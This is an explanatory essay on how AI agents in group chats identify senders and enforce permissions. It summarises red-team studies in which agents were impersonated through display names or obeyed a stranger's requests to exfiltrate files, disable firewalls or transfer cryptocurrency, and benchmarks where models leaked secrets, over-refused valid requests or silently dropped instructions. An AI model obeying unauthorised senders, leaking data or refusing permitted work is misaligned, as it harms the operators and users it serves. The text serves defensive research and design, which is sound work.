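A comment on a Hermes card at least has an author name, though anyone at the command line can choose it. A message from a group chat may reach the model with no name. The chat platform can identify the account that sent it because members have to sign in. It matters to the shop whether that information is still available when the agent or its tools decide about a refund.

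### From the channel to the user role

Suppose the supplier mentions the agent in the shop's channel and asks for a full refund on order 1182. The message goes through four steps.

1. The platform sends the gateway an event. It contains the text, the channel, the supplier's display name and a stable sender ID.
2. The gateway decides whether to accept the message. In the routine that OpenClaw's *Groups* describes, it checks whether the agent may act in this group, then whether the message mentions the agent. If there is no mention, the gateway keeps the message as context for a later turn.
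3. The gateway writes the text that the model will read. Its programmers decide whether the sender's name or ID goes into that text.
4. The gateway adds the text to the group's session in the user role and calls the model.

The chat service's event includes a stable ID for the sender at the first step. An issue report for LettaBot, which connects an agent to several chat services, lists where to find this ID in events from Discord, Telegram, Slack, WhatsApp and Signal. On Telegram it is a number that never changes, and on WhatsApp it can be the sender's phone number. If the model's input doesn't identify the sender, the gateway has usually dropped the information in step 3.

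By default, OpenClaw keeps one session for each group. If all four people ask for something in one morning, the model receives a single conversation in which "the user" has made four requests. A single prompt can also contain several people's words. If Cleo and the supplier argue about an order before Ben mentions the agent, the gateway can put their messages ahead of Ben's.

### Four grades of identity

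Gateways differ in how much they pass on, and to what. The table supposes that someone wants to be taken for Ana.

| What comes with the message | What a check can establish | How another member could imitate Ana |
|---|---|---|
| No label | Someone who can post in the channel sent it | By posting anything |
| A display name in the text | An account showing the name "Ana" sent it, if the label is genuine | By changing their own display name, or by typing a false label inside a message |
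| A stable sender ID in the text | Ana's account sent it, if the label is genuine | By typing a false label that contains Ana's ID |
| A stable sender ID outside the text, checked by code | Ana's account sent it | Only by taking over her account, or software between the platform and the check |

A display name is weak evidence of who sent a message, even if nobody is trying to deceive. Roam's *Sender Profiles* describes a chat platform on which an app can set the name and picture shown with each message it posts. The app's permissions stay the same whatever name it shows.

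A display name can mislead an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a live experiment in which twenty AI researchers probed a set of OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The agents had Discord and email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines. In one of the eleven case studies, a participant posed as an agent's owner by taking the owner's display name. The agent caught the attempt in the channel they already shared, but accepted the impostor in a new one. Presumably the agent could compare the message with earlier ones in the first channel, but had no history to check in the new one.

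If an agent mistakes an impostor for its owner, the effects can outlast the conversation. The agents in the study could rewrite their own operating instructions, so an impostor who fooled an agent once could ask it to change its record of who its owner is. The study was exploratory, and a single successful impersonation shows that the weakness exists but not how often anyone would exploit it.

The LettaBot report asks for the third grade. It proposes including the sender ID in what the agent reads, so that the agent can rely on it "instead of the mutable display name" for decisions that depend on identity. The report treats this as separate from an existing proposal to restrict LettaBot's typed commands to authorised users. That restriction would not affect requests made in ordinary conversation.

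A stable ID in the text protects against renaming, but the model still receives it as text alongside the sender's own words. Members of a WhatsApp group can usually see each other's phone numbers, so the supplier could type a convincing label with Ana's number in it. A gateway can make this harder by removing lookalike labels from messages and putting the real ones in a separate block. OpenClaw puts participants' names in a fenced block marked as untrusted metadata. This is sensible because members choose their own display names, which could contain instructions. But the fence is also only text, and Ye and colleagues found that style can affect how a model identifies the speaker more than labels do.

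The fourth grade is the only one in which the model doesn't make the decision. In OpenClaw's published code, the rules that decide which tools a sender may use receive the sender's ID, name, username and phone number as separate fields. The code still has to compare the right field. OpenClaw also lets an operator write such a rule for a display name, but that rule is no stronger than the second grade, even though no model is involved. Vulners' *OpenClaw's elevated allowFrom accepted broader identity signals than specified within sender-scoped authorization* describes a related flaw, in which a list of people with elevated permissions matched on more details than it should have. Since the fix, the list matches only the sender's own identity unless the operator explicitly chooses details that can change.

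Even a perfect check of the fourth grade shows only which account sent the message that started the turn. Someone else may be using Ana's phone. More often, the prompt will also contain other people's words. OpenClaw chooses the available tools based on who made the current request, not on everyone whose text the model can see. If Ben asks about order 1182 just after the supplier has demanded a refund, the agent reads the demand while it has Ben's permissions.

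### Why a better judge does not help

One might hope that a sufficiently careful model could manage without labels. Suppose, though, that Ana's messages and the supplier's look the same to whatever makes the decision, whether that is a model, a filter or a person reading the transcript. The check accepts some proportion *a* of these messages. It cannot accept Ana's more often than the supplier's, since it has nothing to tell them apart by. It therefore refuses a proportion 1 − *a* of the authorised requests and accepts a proportion *a* of the unauthorised ones, and the two error rates always sum to one:

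$$(1 - a) + a = 1$$

Adjusting the check reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. Suppose the shop's agent receives 200 refund requests in a month, 160 from people entitled to make them and 40 from people who are not. With *a* = 0.9, the agent wrongly refuses 16 requests and wrongly grants 36. With a stricter setting of *a* = 0.5, it would wrongly grant only 20 but wrongly refuse 80.

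Counting mistakes can also point to the wrong setting. The total is 160 − 120*a*, which is lowest when *a* = 1 and the check accepts everything, including all 40 unauthorised refunds. The two mistakes don't cost the same, however. If a wrongful refund costs *k* times as much as a wrongful refusal, the expected cost is

$$160(1-a) + 40ka$$

This is a straight line in *a*, so no setting in between beats the better of the two extremes. The shop should accept all unlabelled requests if *k* is below 4 and refuse them all if it is above 4. A wrongful refusal takes Ana a minute to fix, because she can pay the refund by hand, while a wrongful refund loses the shop the price of a teapot. So the best policy for refunds is almost certainly to refuse all unlabelled requests.

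In practice, of course, people don't write alike. Ana may be curt, and the supplier may always mention his invoices. Suppose these differences let the check accept 90% of the authorised requests but only 30% of the others. It would then carry out 12 wrongful refunds instead of 36, with the same 16 refusals. In general, the lowest sum of the two error rates that any check can reach is 1 − *d*, where

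$$d = \max_{S}\big(P_{\text{authorised}}(S) - P_{\text{unauthorised}}(S)\big)$$

Here *S* is any set of possible messages, and *P* is the probability that a request of a given kind falls in *S*. If the two kinds look identical, *d* is 0 and the error rates sum to one, as before. If they never overlap, *d* is 1 and a perfect check is possible. In the example, *d* is at least 0.6.

*d* depends on the people the check is meant to stop. The supplier can read everything Ana writes in the channel, and he can have a language model copy her style. The better the copy, the closer the number of wrongful refunds gets to 36 again. Short requests also give a check little evidence of who wrote them, since anyone who wants order 1182 refunded will name the order and the amount. And Ana might fail the check herself when she is in a hurry.

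A message's content can identify its sender if it includes something only the sender could produce, such as a one-time code from Ana's phone. A fixed password would work only once, because everyone in the channel could then read it. But a one-time code is itself a form of sender identity, so the agent would still be relying on one.

### What an unlabelled message may safely do

Refusing unlabelled refunds doesn't mean that the agent has to refuse everything. Let *M* be the set of everyone who could have written the message, and *P*(*m*) the permissions of member *m*. The agent can safely allow

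$$P_{\text{unlabelled}} = \bigcap_{m \in M} P(m)$$

To avoid giving anyone more than their own permissions, an agent that cannot tell who sent a message in a group chat should allow only the actions that every possible sender may order. If it allowed any other action, a possible sender who may not order that action could get it done by posting the message. Lampson and colleagues' treatment of groups implies this rule when applied to a sender who could be any one of the members.

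The supplier in the shop's channel has no permissions, so an unlabelled message there can't be used to do anything. If he weren't in the channel, such a message could be used to read orders, because Ana, Ben and Cleo are all allowed to do that. Even then, Ana and Ben couldn't order a refund of any size there, because Cleo is only allowed to read orders.

*M* is often larger than the staff list. It includes any app that can post in the channel and anyone who could join through an invitation link. It must also include former members if their messages are still in the session. If the supplier leaves the channel in the afternoon, his request from the morning may still be in the history given to the model, with nothing to show that its sender has left.

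Partial information about a sender can still be enough to restore some permissions. If the platform marks guest accounts and the gateway's code checks the mark, an unmarked message can only come from Ana, Ben or Cleo. The agent can then look up orders while the supplier is present, as long as it hasn't read his messages.

This default is harsh, because Cleo could no longer look up orders through the agent once Ana invited a single guest. A shop that found its agent useless might well switch the rule off. The shop has a better option than guessing, since the event from the platform already gives the gateway the sender's ID.

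### Fifteen requests from a stranger

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested an agent that had no such default. They ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine and gave it real test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail, along with a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. An attacker tried to get the agent to do one of five things: email wallet files to an outsider, switch off the firewall and automatic security updates, download and run an untrusted script, forward a summary of the private inbox, or transfer cryptocurrency.

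The researchers ran the benchmark's 169 cases with each of five models. In 15 cases, the attacker was in a group chat with the agent, mentioned the agent and asked for the action. In the others, the agent came across the request during an ordinary task, in an email, a local file, an online tutorial or a code package. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's text affected what the agent did and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

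| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local file (50) | Online tutorial (50) | Code package (4) | All (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 10.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 100 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100 | 20 | 34 | 0 | 100 | 27.2 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 6 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 12 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 29.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model overall. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against it, 15 came through group chats. Choosing a more resistant model would therefore have greatly reduced the risk from files and email, but not the risk from group chats.

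The 100% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 15 cases, with one direct request for each of the same five goals on three platforms. Even if the cases were independent, all 15 requests would succeed about one time in twenty if the true success rate were 82%. Zhao and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs. GPT-5.3 judged the outcomes, though the researchers also checked sent emails, transaction records and security settings where an action would have left a trace.

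The emails and group messages also differed in more than their channel, so the gap between 2% and 100% has several possible causes. The emails used ten kinds of disguise, such as a forged chain of approvals, while the group messages contained plain requests. The agent came across each email in the middle of another task, but the group message was the task itself. A direct request may be easier to follow than one that the agent has to find inside something else.

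Zhao and colleagues looked for a cause of the group-chat failures in OpenClaw's code. The code gives group messages the role "user", the same role it gives the owner's messages, and gives tool results the role "toolResult". They call this a main immediate cause of the failures. The explanation is plausible, because a model trained to rank users above tools would be working as its developers intended if it gave group messages more authority than tool results. But Zhao and colleagues did not test the explanation by delivering the same request in both roles.

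The attacker's account had never gone through the pairing that OpenClaw requires for private chats, so it could not message the agent directly. The gateway could therefore distinguish the attacker from an approved contact, and did so in private chats, but the distinction had no effect in the group. OpenClaw's restrictions on owner-only tools did not stop the attacks either, because the agent could reach its email and wallet through a general tool for running commands.

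### Were the messages really unlabelled?

This result probably doesn't show what happens at the first grade, with no label at all. Zhao and colleagues show the role that OpenClaw gives to a group message, but not the full text that it puts there. According to *group messages*, a guide in OpenClaw's repository, each batch of messages from a WhatsApp group ends with the sender's name and phone number. A change recorded in *fix: unify inbound sender labels* adds sender labels to live group messages on the other platforms. Both appear to be older than the version that Zhao and colleagues tested.

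If so, the models could see that the request came from an unfamiliar name or number and carried it out anyway. This doesn't show that they ignored the label, because Zhao and colleagues describe no instruction that told the models who could order a transfer, and without one a phone number means very little. Likewise, the supplier's name on a message wouldn't help the shop's agent if nobody had told it that he isn't allowed refunds. The result doesn't show what models do when they have both the labels and the rules.

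The setup may also not have been typical. Zhao and colleagues used OpenClaw's "open" group policy, which lets anyone in a group use the agent by mentioning it, and they describe this policy as the default. It was the default when the software was still called Clawdbot, according to documentation from that time. But by 12 January 2026, OpenClaw's *Groups* (2026) gave the default as "allowlist", which blocks senders whom the operator has not approved. The experiment used version 2026.3.24, which, judging by its number, was released in late March. The researchers may have carried over older settings, or the documentation may not have matched the code.

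In the current documentation, too, the default is "allowlist", and an empty list blocks all group messages. The exceptions are a few workplace chat services, such as ClickClack, where OpenClaw trusts everyone in the workspace by default. One of its commands checks an installation's security settings and can change common open group policies to allowlists. On most platforms, someone who installs OpenClaw today and leaves the settings alone should therefore not be exposed to these 15 attacks. The results apply to groups that an operator has opened to everyone, which people do for convenience.

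### Injection or an access setting

Zhao and colleagues class all 169 cases as indirect prompt injection. The emails clearly fit that term, since the agent came across the instructions while reading its inbox for another purpose. The group messages fit it less well, because the attacker addressed the agent openly and the gateway was set to take requests from anyone in the group.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats such cases as a matter of access. Under this model, everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use its tools, and people who don't trust one another should not share a gateway. OpenClaw takes no action on vulnerability reports that involve only prompt injection and don't show a way around its access rules or sandbox. Its developers say most failures are cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

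The access view seems more accurate for the attacks in LivePI, since one setting would have kept the stranger's message from reaching the model. Training against injection is unlikely to help much if the harmful request has the same form and position as a legitimate one.

The view is less convincing as an account of what the operator has authorised. Suppose Ana opens the group so that colleagues can ask when deliveries are due. She has let the supplier start the agent, but she has hardly agreed to pay him whatever he asks for. OpenClaw's rule that everyone shares the agent's authority is a fair warning about what the software will do, but Ana may not have read it, and it doesn't describe what she meant.

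An allowlist also controls only who may start the agent. If Ana adds Cleo to the list, Cleo can ask for a refund, and without further rules the agent has no more reason to refuse her than it had to refuse the stranger. The list does not keep out the supplier's words either, because OpenClaw by default passes quoted messages and earlier chat to the model regardless of who wrote them. If Ben quotes the supplier's demand and asks the agent what it is about, the demand reaches the model through an allowed member. If the agent then pays the refund, the demand has worked as a prompt injection in the ordinary sense.

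### A defence that does not ask who is speaking

Zhao and colleagues also built a defence with two layers. Before the model reads the prompt, the first layer scans it for patterns such as attempts to override instructions, false claims of authority and hidden text. The second checks each tool call before it runs, using fixed rules based on the tool, the values the model has supplied, any warnings from the first layer and whether the session has already accessed sensitive data. Each rule can allow the call, send it to a person for review or block it, and the strictest result applies.

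The researchers added seven rules for the resources in their test, including wallets, firewall settings and email. The success rate with GPT-5.3-Codex then fell from 27.2% to zero. They also ran the agent on 123 harmless tasks from another benchmark, PinchBench, to see how much the defence interfered with ordinary work. Of 899 tool calls, the defence sent eight for review and blocked one.

These results are good, but the test was narrow. Zhao and colleagues wrote the rules with these attacks in mind, tried the defence with only one model, and warn that it should not count as general protection. The figure of zero holds only if the reviewer would have refused the calls that the defence stopped and sent for review. They note that many of the tools in the harmless tasks fell outside their added rules. If the rules covered refunds, a shop that pays them every day would have far more than 1% of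 its calls interrupted.

The first layer would probably contribute little against a plain request in a group chat, which may contain none of the patterns it looks for. Most of the protection must come from the second layer, but the example input that Zhao and colleagues publish for it has no sender field. The second layer can identify a transfer as risky but cannot determine whether the owner asked for it. In the shop, a rule of this kind would hold both the supplier's refund and Ben's $40 refund for review. The reviewer could release Ben's and refuse the supplier's only if the gateway had kept the sender ID and shown it with each request.

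## How well models weigh participants who are correctly labelled

The stranger in OpenClaw's group chats succeeded with all fifteen requests, but the models apparently had no instructions about who could give which orders. Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues built to test agents with several users, is a fairer test of a model's judgement because it labels every message correctly and states each person's authority. If models did well on it, the shop might need little more than accurate labels and a good system message.

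### Many users, one decision

Yang and colleagues describe the agent's task as choosing the action that best serves everyone within the rules:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \big[\, w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a) \,\big]$$

Here *a*\* is the action the agent should choose, and *N* is the number of users. *U*ᵢ(*a*) measures how well action *a* serves user *i*, given that user's private information and authority, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that user's interests. The agent must choose from 𝓕, the set of actions that the policy allows, given the information the users share.

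In the sum, one person's wish can outweigh another's if it is strong enough. The constraint doesn't allow this, so Cleo's $400 refund stays outside 𝓕 however much she wants it. The shop's permissions belong in the constraint, and the weights matter only for choices that the rules leave open, such as whose request the agent handles first. Muses-Bench fixes both the constraint and the weights in advance, so it tests whether models comply with a stated policy and doesn't test whether they can work out a fair one.

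### Choosing between requests

The researchers tested 26 models with requests from simulated company staff, whose authority ran from 1 for an intern to 10 for a top executive. The model received all the requests together in the user role, each with its author's name.

In 304 scenarios, the model had to list which requests it would accept, and higher authority won when requests conflicted. The score compares the set *A* of requests it accepted with the set *V* that it should have accepted:

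$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}$$

If three of four requests were valid and the agent accepted all four, it would score 6/7, or about 86%. A second test checked whether the model followed the instructions that should take priority, using requirements that code can verify, such as a word limit. A third gave the model a secret to protect and a list of the people allowed to see it. Privacy is the share of unauthorised users who did not receive the secret, and utility is the share of authorised users who did. The table shows six of the 26 models, with scores out of 100.

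| Model | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 95.9 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 |

The best selection scores are encouraging, but newer versions of a model do not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, largely because it left out requests it should have accepted. GPT-5.4 recovered only part of the loss. A shop that relied on the model's judgement would have to retest it after every upgrade.

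Models carried out requests less accurately when the requests conflicted. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 92.4% to 82.0% for Qwen3.5-397B, but only from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the conflict, but one of their controls gave mixed results. They gave four older models the highest-ranked users' requests from the conflict scenarios, with no other users present. Accuracy rose by 11.0 percentage points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, barely changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For at least the last two models, competing requests don't seem to explain the errors, and the tasks in the conflict scenarios may just be harder.

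A further test, in which the agent arranged a meeting, was the hardest. Even GLM-5.3 found a valid time in only 80.1% of cases.

### Guarding a secret for ten rounds

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never disclosed the secret to the wrong person, but it failed to give it to about two in five of the people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 served more of the entitled people but also gave access to roughly one in eleven unauthorised users. If the shop's agent treated order records the same way, it would often turn Cleo away when running on GPT-5.6 Sol and sometimes answer the supplier when running on Claude Sonnet 5. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so a model can protect a secret and still serve the people entitled to it.

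Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, a decline that a test with a single question would have missed. In some scenarios, the unauthorised users claimed permission they didn't have, pressed for a quick answer or played a role. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away a session ID while saying that access to the vault was prohibited. It seems to have applied the rule to the vault but not to the information inside.

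The researchers also reran conversations with only one user speaking, keeping the policy and attack script the same. GPT-5.2's utility score rose from 60.3 to 99.5 when an authorised user was alone with it, but its privacy score fell from 100 to 68.1 when an attacker was alone with it. Who else is talking should not affect whether someone may see a record, but for this model it evidently did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score instead rose, from 78.3 with others present to 89.6 with the attacker alone, so the shop would need to measure the effect for its own model before correcting for it.

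### Clearer rules, fewer requests

The form of the label, which is easy to change, made little difference. Yang and colleagues tried the user's name followed by "says", the name followed by a colon, and XML tags around the message. Privacy and utility varied much less between these formats than between models.

The same four older models were also tested with a fuller policy, which added a register of each user's verified identity, role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. The additions raised execution accuracy by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and lowered it by 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were small enough to be due to chance.

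A more drastic treatment used a gate to remove every lower-ranked request before the model read anything. GPT-4o-mini gained 15.3 points, while Qwen3-30B lost 5.2, which could again be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gate may also remove context the model needs. If the shop's harness deleted Cleo's messages, for example, the agent might lose the order number Ben was referring to. The gate worked from a perfect list of whom to keep, so its results show what filtering could achieve under ideal conditions.

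### When ranks multiply

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* tests a harder version of the problem, in which the instructions carry explicit ranks, up to 12 in one task. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the 853 tasks. One broken instruction fails the whole task, but this strict scoring only partly explains the low pass rate. Accuracy also fell when the researchers added ranks and conflicts while keeping the number of instructions the model had to obey the same.

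Changing the notation from "the lowest number wins" to "the highest number wins" lowered GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks by 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 8.0 points. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's coding score from 15.5% to 60.9%, but the score then levelled off.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on short conflicting instructions and found that none followed even two declared ranks in at least 95% of usable replies. One of the best, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning switched on, followed the declared ranks in 98.5% of the replies that obeyed one of the instructions, but in only 87.1% of all usable replies, because it sometimes obeyed none. In separate tests with two conflicting instructions and no declared ranks, at most 2.9% of the replies that chose a side mentioned a conflict or hedged. If the agent dropped Ana's instruction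 in favour of Ben's, it probably wouldn't tell her.

A shop with four people needs few ranks, but ranks don't really describe its permissions. If only Ben could pay refunds and only Cleo could change delivery addresses, neither would outrank the other, so no ranking could express those permissions. The list of authorised names in the secrets test is closer to what the shop needs.

Ranks can also lead a model to apply its own ideas about seniority. Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to people with the most junior titles and told the models that authority followed ownership of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while the other three models they tested were unaffected. The shop could have this problem if a junior bookkeeper were the only person allowed to approve large refunds.

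### A separate role for each person

One response is to train models with a separate role for each person. Yang and colleagues call for message formats with a field each for identity, authority, provenance and visibility, whereas every label in Muses-Bench was ordinary text.

The best argument for this is that much of an agent's work in a group involves no permission check. The agent has to recognise that Ana's "is this right?" is a question, and decide what to leave out of a summary that the supplier will read. Ordinary code can't make these judgements, and a model makes them better if it understands that "the user" is several people who want different things.

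Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show how such training might work. They gave Llama 3.1 8B new markers for the start and end of text at each of five levels: platform rules, developer instructions, a user's saved configuration, the user's message and tool output. They also added a learned signal marking the level of every token (a small unit of text), whereas an ordinary label appears only once.

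The model then learned from pairs of replies, one that followed the higher level and one that followed the lower. Training pushed it to prefer the correct reply by a margin that grew with the seriousness of the mistake:

$$\delta(i,j) = \alpha\,(j-i)\,(k-1-i)$$

Here *i* is the level that should win, *j* is the level that should lose, *k* is the number of levels, and level 0 is the highest. With *k* = 5 and the paper's setting of *α* = 0.3, the margin is 4.8 when tool output overrides platform rules but only 0.3 when it overrides a user's message. Compared with standard preference training, this method made the model follow the ranking more closely and halved its rate of unnecessary refusals.

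That result is promising for five kinds of source in a fixed order, but people's permissions are harder to fix in advance, because Ana can change Ben's limit tomorrow and the shop next door has different staff. A model could have general-purpose roles for a first, second and third person, which the harness would assign. Separate roles could make it clearer who said what, but the model would still have to read the policy text to learn what each person may do. In the tests above, models made mistakes with policy text even when the labels were correct.

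A real role can be weaker than a label. Laddha and colleagues put the same operator policy first in the conversation, either in the real system message or as labelled text in a user message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy took precedence less often when it was in the system message. This held in all 26 configurations, by 6.4 to 48.8 points. Tool descriptions also sit in the system message (the developer message on gpt-oss), which may account for some of the difference.

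OpenAI trained the two gpt-oss models to rank these roles. When the policy came last, it took precedence about 88% of the time if it was in the real developer message, compared with 54% to 63% if it was in labelled text. This suggests that a role helps when training has taught the model what it means, although two models are weak evidence. None of these studies trained a model on roles for separate people.

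### Permissions kept in code

The opposite response is to take the decision away from the model. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) argue in *Harness-MU* that software can look up, during a run, who is authorised, what is restricted and whose instructions take precedence. Their harness has four parts.

1. The Gatekeeper, which is ordinary code, looks up each user's permissions before any model runs.
2. The Mediator makes a plan for each user, such as granting the request or refusing it and offering other help. It uses a language model but has to take the permissions as given.
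3. A separate Worker answers each user. It is a fresh call to the model that receives that user's request and plan, without the other users' histories.
4. The ComplianceChecker, also ordinary code, searches each reply for protected text. If the recipient isn't authorised, it replaces the reply with a refusal.

For instructions about the form of an answer, the checker instead reports any broken requirement so that the model can try again.

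Fan and colleagues compared this harness with Muses-Bench's usual single agent, using four models. The table shows percentages without and with the harness.

| Model | Privacy | Utility | Accuracy when requests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 → 100 | 59.7 → 98.9 | 87.0 → 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 → 100 | 71.5 → 99.2 | 85.1 → 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 → 100 | 69.7 → 99.1 | 58.1 → 92.3 |
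| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 → 100 | 25.7 → 58.9 | 30.9 → 78.1 |

The perfect privacy scores are weaker evidence than they look. The checker blocks any reply that contains a listed secret string, and the benchmark counts leaks by searching for the same strings. A reply that put spaces between a password's letters would pass both. Fan and colleagues call the permission boundaries "unbreakable" but acknowledge that disguised text could evade the matching. Before the checker ran, the Workers leaked about as often as the ordinary agent. With DeepSeek, the Workers scored 93.2 on privacy and the ordinary agent scored 92.6. So giving each user a separate call did little for privacy, and the checker produced almost all of the gain.

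Those leaks also suggest that the Workers had the secret in their input even when answering someone who wasn't allowed to see it. Leaving it out would be a simpler protection, because a model can't paraphrase a record it hasn't received.

The gain in utility is more persuasive, because the filter never blocked an authorised reply, so it can't have caused the improvement. The gain also fits the finding that all four models Yang and colleagues tested served authorised users better when those users were alone. Even so, GPT-4.1 nano failed about two in five authorised users despite a plan with instructions to grant their requests. Code that stops a model from giving too much can't also make a weak model helpful, though for a simple lookup the harness could send the record itself.

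The accuracy gains have a similar weakness to that of the privacy scores, since the harness let models retry using the same checks that later scored them. When requests conflicted, retries accounted for about half the improvement for DeepSeek and Qwen, but only a small part for the other two models. GPT-4.1 nano reached 71.6% before any retry.

With DeepSeek, the average scenario used 151,600 tokens instead of 29,800 and 50.6 model calls instead of 6.1. It took slightly less time, 131 seconds instead of 148, because the Workers ran in parallel. Five times as many tokens is a large increase for answering four people in a shop, but the separate Workers use most of them. The permission lookup and the final check use none.

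### Which decisions to leave to the model

The evidence favours using code to enforce permissions that the shop can state exactly. To enforce a rule that Ben may refund up to $200, code has to verify the sender and compare two numbers, and a model that gets this right 97% of the time is a poor substitute. Training is more promising for the judgements that remain after the code has decided what is allowed, and it could reduce the refusals that make a cautious agent useless.

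Code can confirm that a request is within someone's permissions, but not that the request makes sense. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, found that checks outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. However, a sender with a valid permission still induced file deletions within that permission's scope in 31 of 42 trials.

Most of the evidence for both positions comes from simulated users. In Muses-Bench, a language model played the users in the secrets and meeting tests. Replacing it with a weaker one left the privacy scores of three models statistically unchanged, but cut their success at arranging meetings by 3 to 28 points. Human raters found a sample of 60 scenarios plausible, which supports the realism of the situations but not of the users' behaviour in them. Fan and colleagues also used simulated users, and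 each scenario came with the correct permissions. In a real shop, Ana might tell Ben in the corridor that he can approve larger refunds this week, and the change would not be recorded in the register or passed on to the model.

Agents could not move money in either benchmark, and Fan and colleagues leave tools with real effects to future work. Refunds may be easier to protect than secrets, because an agent can leak a secret in any wording, while a refund has to go through one tool with an order number and an amount that code can check.

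## Attaching permissions to the sender, the channel, the agent or the audience

To check a refund against a limit in code, the shop has to decide whose limit applies. In a shared channel, it could use the permissions of the person who sent the message, of the channel, or of the agent as a whole. It could also consider the audience, meaning everyone who can read the reply.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and the supplier are all in the channel, and Ben asks the agent to refund $40 on order 1182 and report what the customer wrote about it. The agent should pay the refund and tell Ben what the customer wrote, without letting the supplier see it. If Cleo makes the same request, the agent should refuse the refund but still tell her what the customer wrote, because she may read orders.

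| Permissions come from | Ben's refund | Cleo's refund | The customer's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Right answer* | *Pay* | *Refuse* | *Staff see it, the supplier doesn't* |
| The sender | Pay | Refuse | Everyone sees it |
| The channel, with access to orders and refunds | Pay | Pay | Everyone sees it |
| The channel, limited to what the supplier may do | Refuse | Refuse | Nobody sees it |
| The agent as a whole | Pay | Pay | Everyone sees it |
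| The audience | No answer | No answer | The agent keeps it out of the channel |

The shop gets the right answers by using the sender's permissions for the refund and the audience's permissions for the note, as long as the agent can also reply in a private message. No single row is right in every case.

### A credential for each person

Girouard's *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent* describes how Keycard, a company that sells credentials for agents, turns a sender ID from the workplace chat service Slack into permissions.

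1. The agent's software verifies that the message and its sender ID came from Slack. They include no credential that a payment company would accept.
2. The software finds the Keycard account that the sender linked to their Slack ID earlier.
3. For each service the agent might use, the software asks Keycard for a short-lived credential limited to what this person may do. It uses RFC 8693, the token exchange standard that could also carry Ana's delegation to a background worker.
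4. The model receives only the tools for which Keycard issued a credential. Someone who hasn't connected a service yet gets a link for doing so, normally in a private message.
5. The log names both the agent and the person it acted for.

The agent would have the refund tool on Ben's turn but not on Cleo's. If Ben has no account of his own at the payment company, Keycard can record who may use the shop's account, but Girouard describes this as a check on access to the service. The refund tool would still have to compare each refund with Ben's $200 limit.

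OpenClaw's per-sender tool rules are simpler to set up, but they change only which tools the model may call. If the agent also has a general tool for running commands, Cleo might reach Ana's key through it. Under Keycard's design, the agent shouldn't hold any credential that can pay refunds while it is working for Cleo.

The same check can apply to approvals. At a Keycard staff meeting, a colleague pressed a button to approve deleting a record in a project tracker, and Keycard blocked the deletion because he had no permission to delete the record. The agent framework in that demonstration accepts approval from anyone in the channel. In the shop, an approval button without Keycard's check would let Cleo approve refunds she cannot order.

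Attaching permissions to the sender works only if each Slack ID is linked to the right person. An early version of Keycard's example agent put the Slack ID in the sign-in link without a signature, so anyone could change it. Cleo could have sent Ana a link containing Cleo's own Slack ID. Once Ana signed in, the agent would have used Ana's permissions to handle Cleo's messages, and Ana's name would have appeared in the log. Keycard now signs the whole request.

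Girouard admits that the design takes more work than a shared account, because each person has to authorise each service. She recommends it for agents that serve one person at a time. She thinks an agent that serves a whole channel should usually have its own identity.

### One request from ten messages

When an agent uses the last sender's credential, the action it takes may have originated with someone else. Suppose the supplier writes in a group thread that a batch of mugs was faulty, and Cleo lists eight orders from that batch. In the tenth message, Ben mentions the agent for the first time and asks it to sort it out, and it refunds all eight orders at $40 each. Every refund is within Ben's limit, and the log names him. But the idea came from the supplier and the list from Cleo, and Ben may only have wanted a draft reply to the customers.

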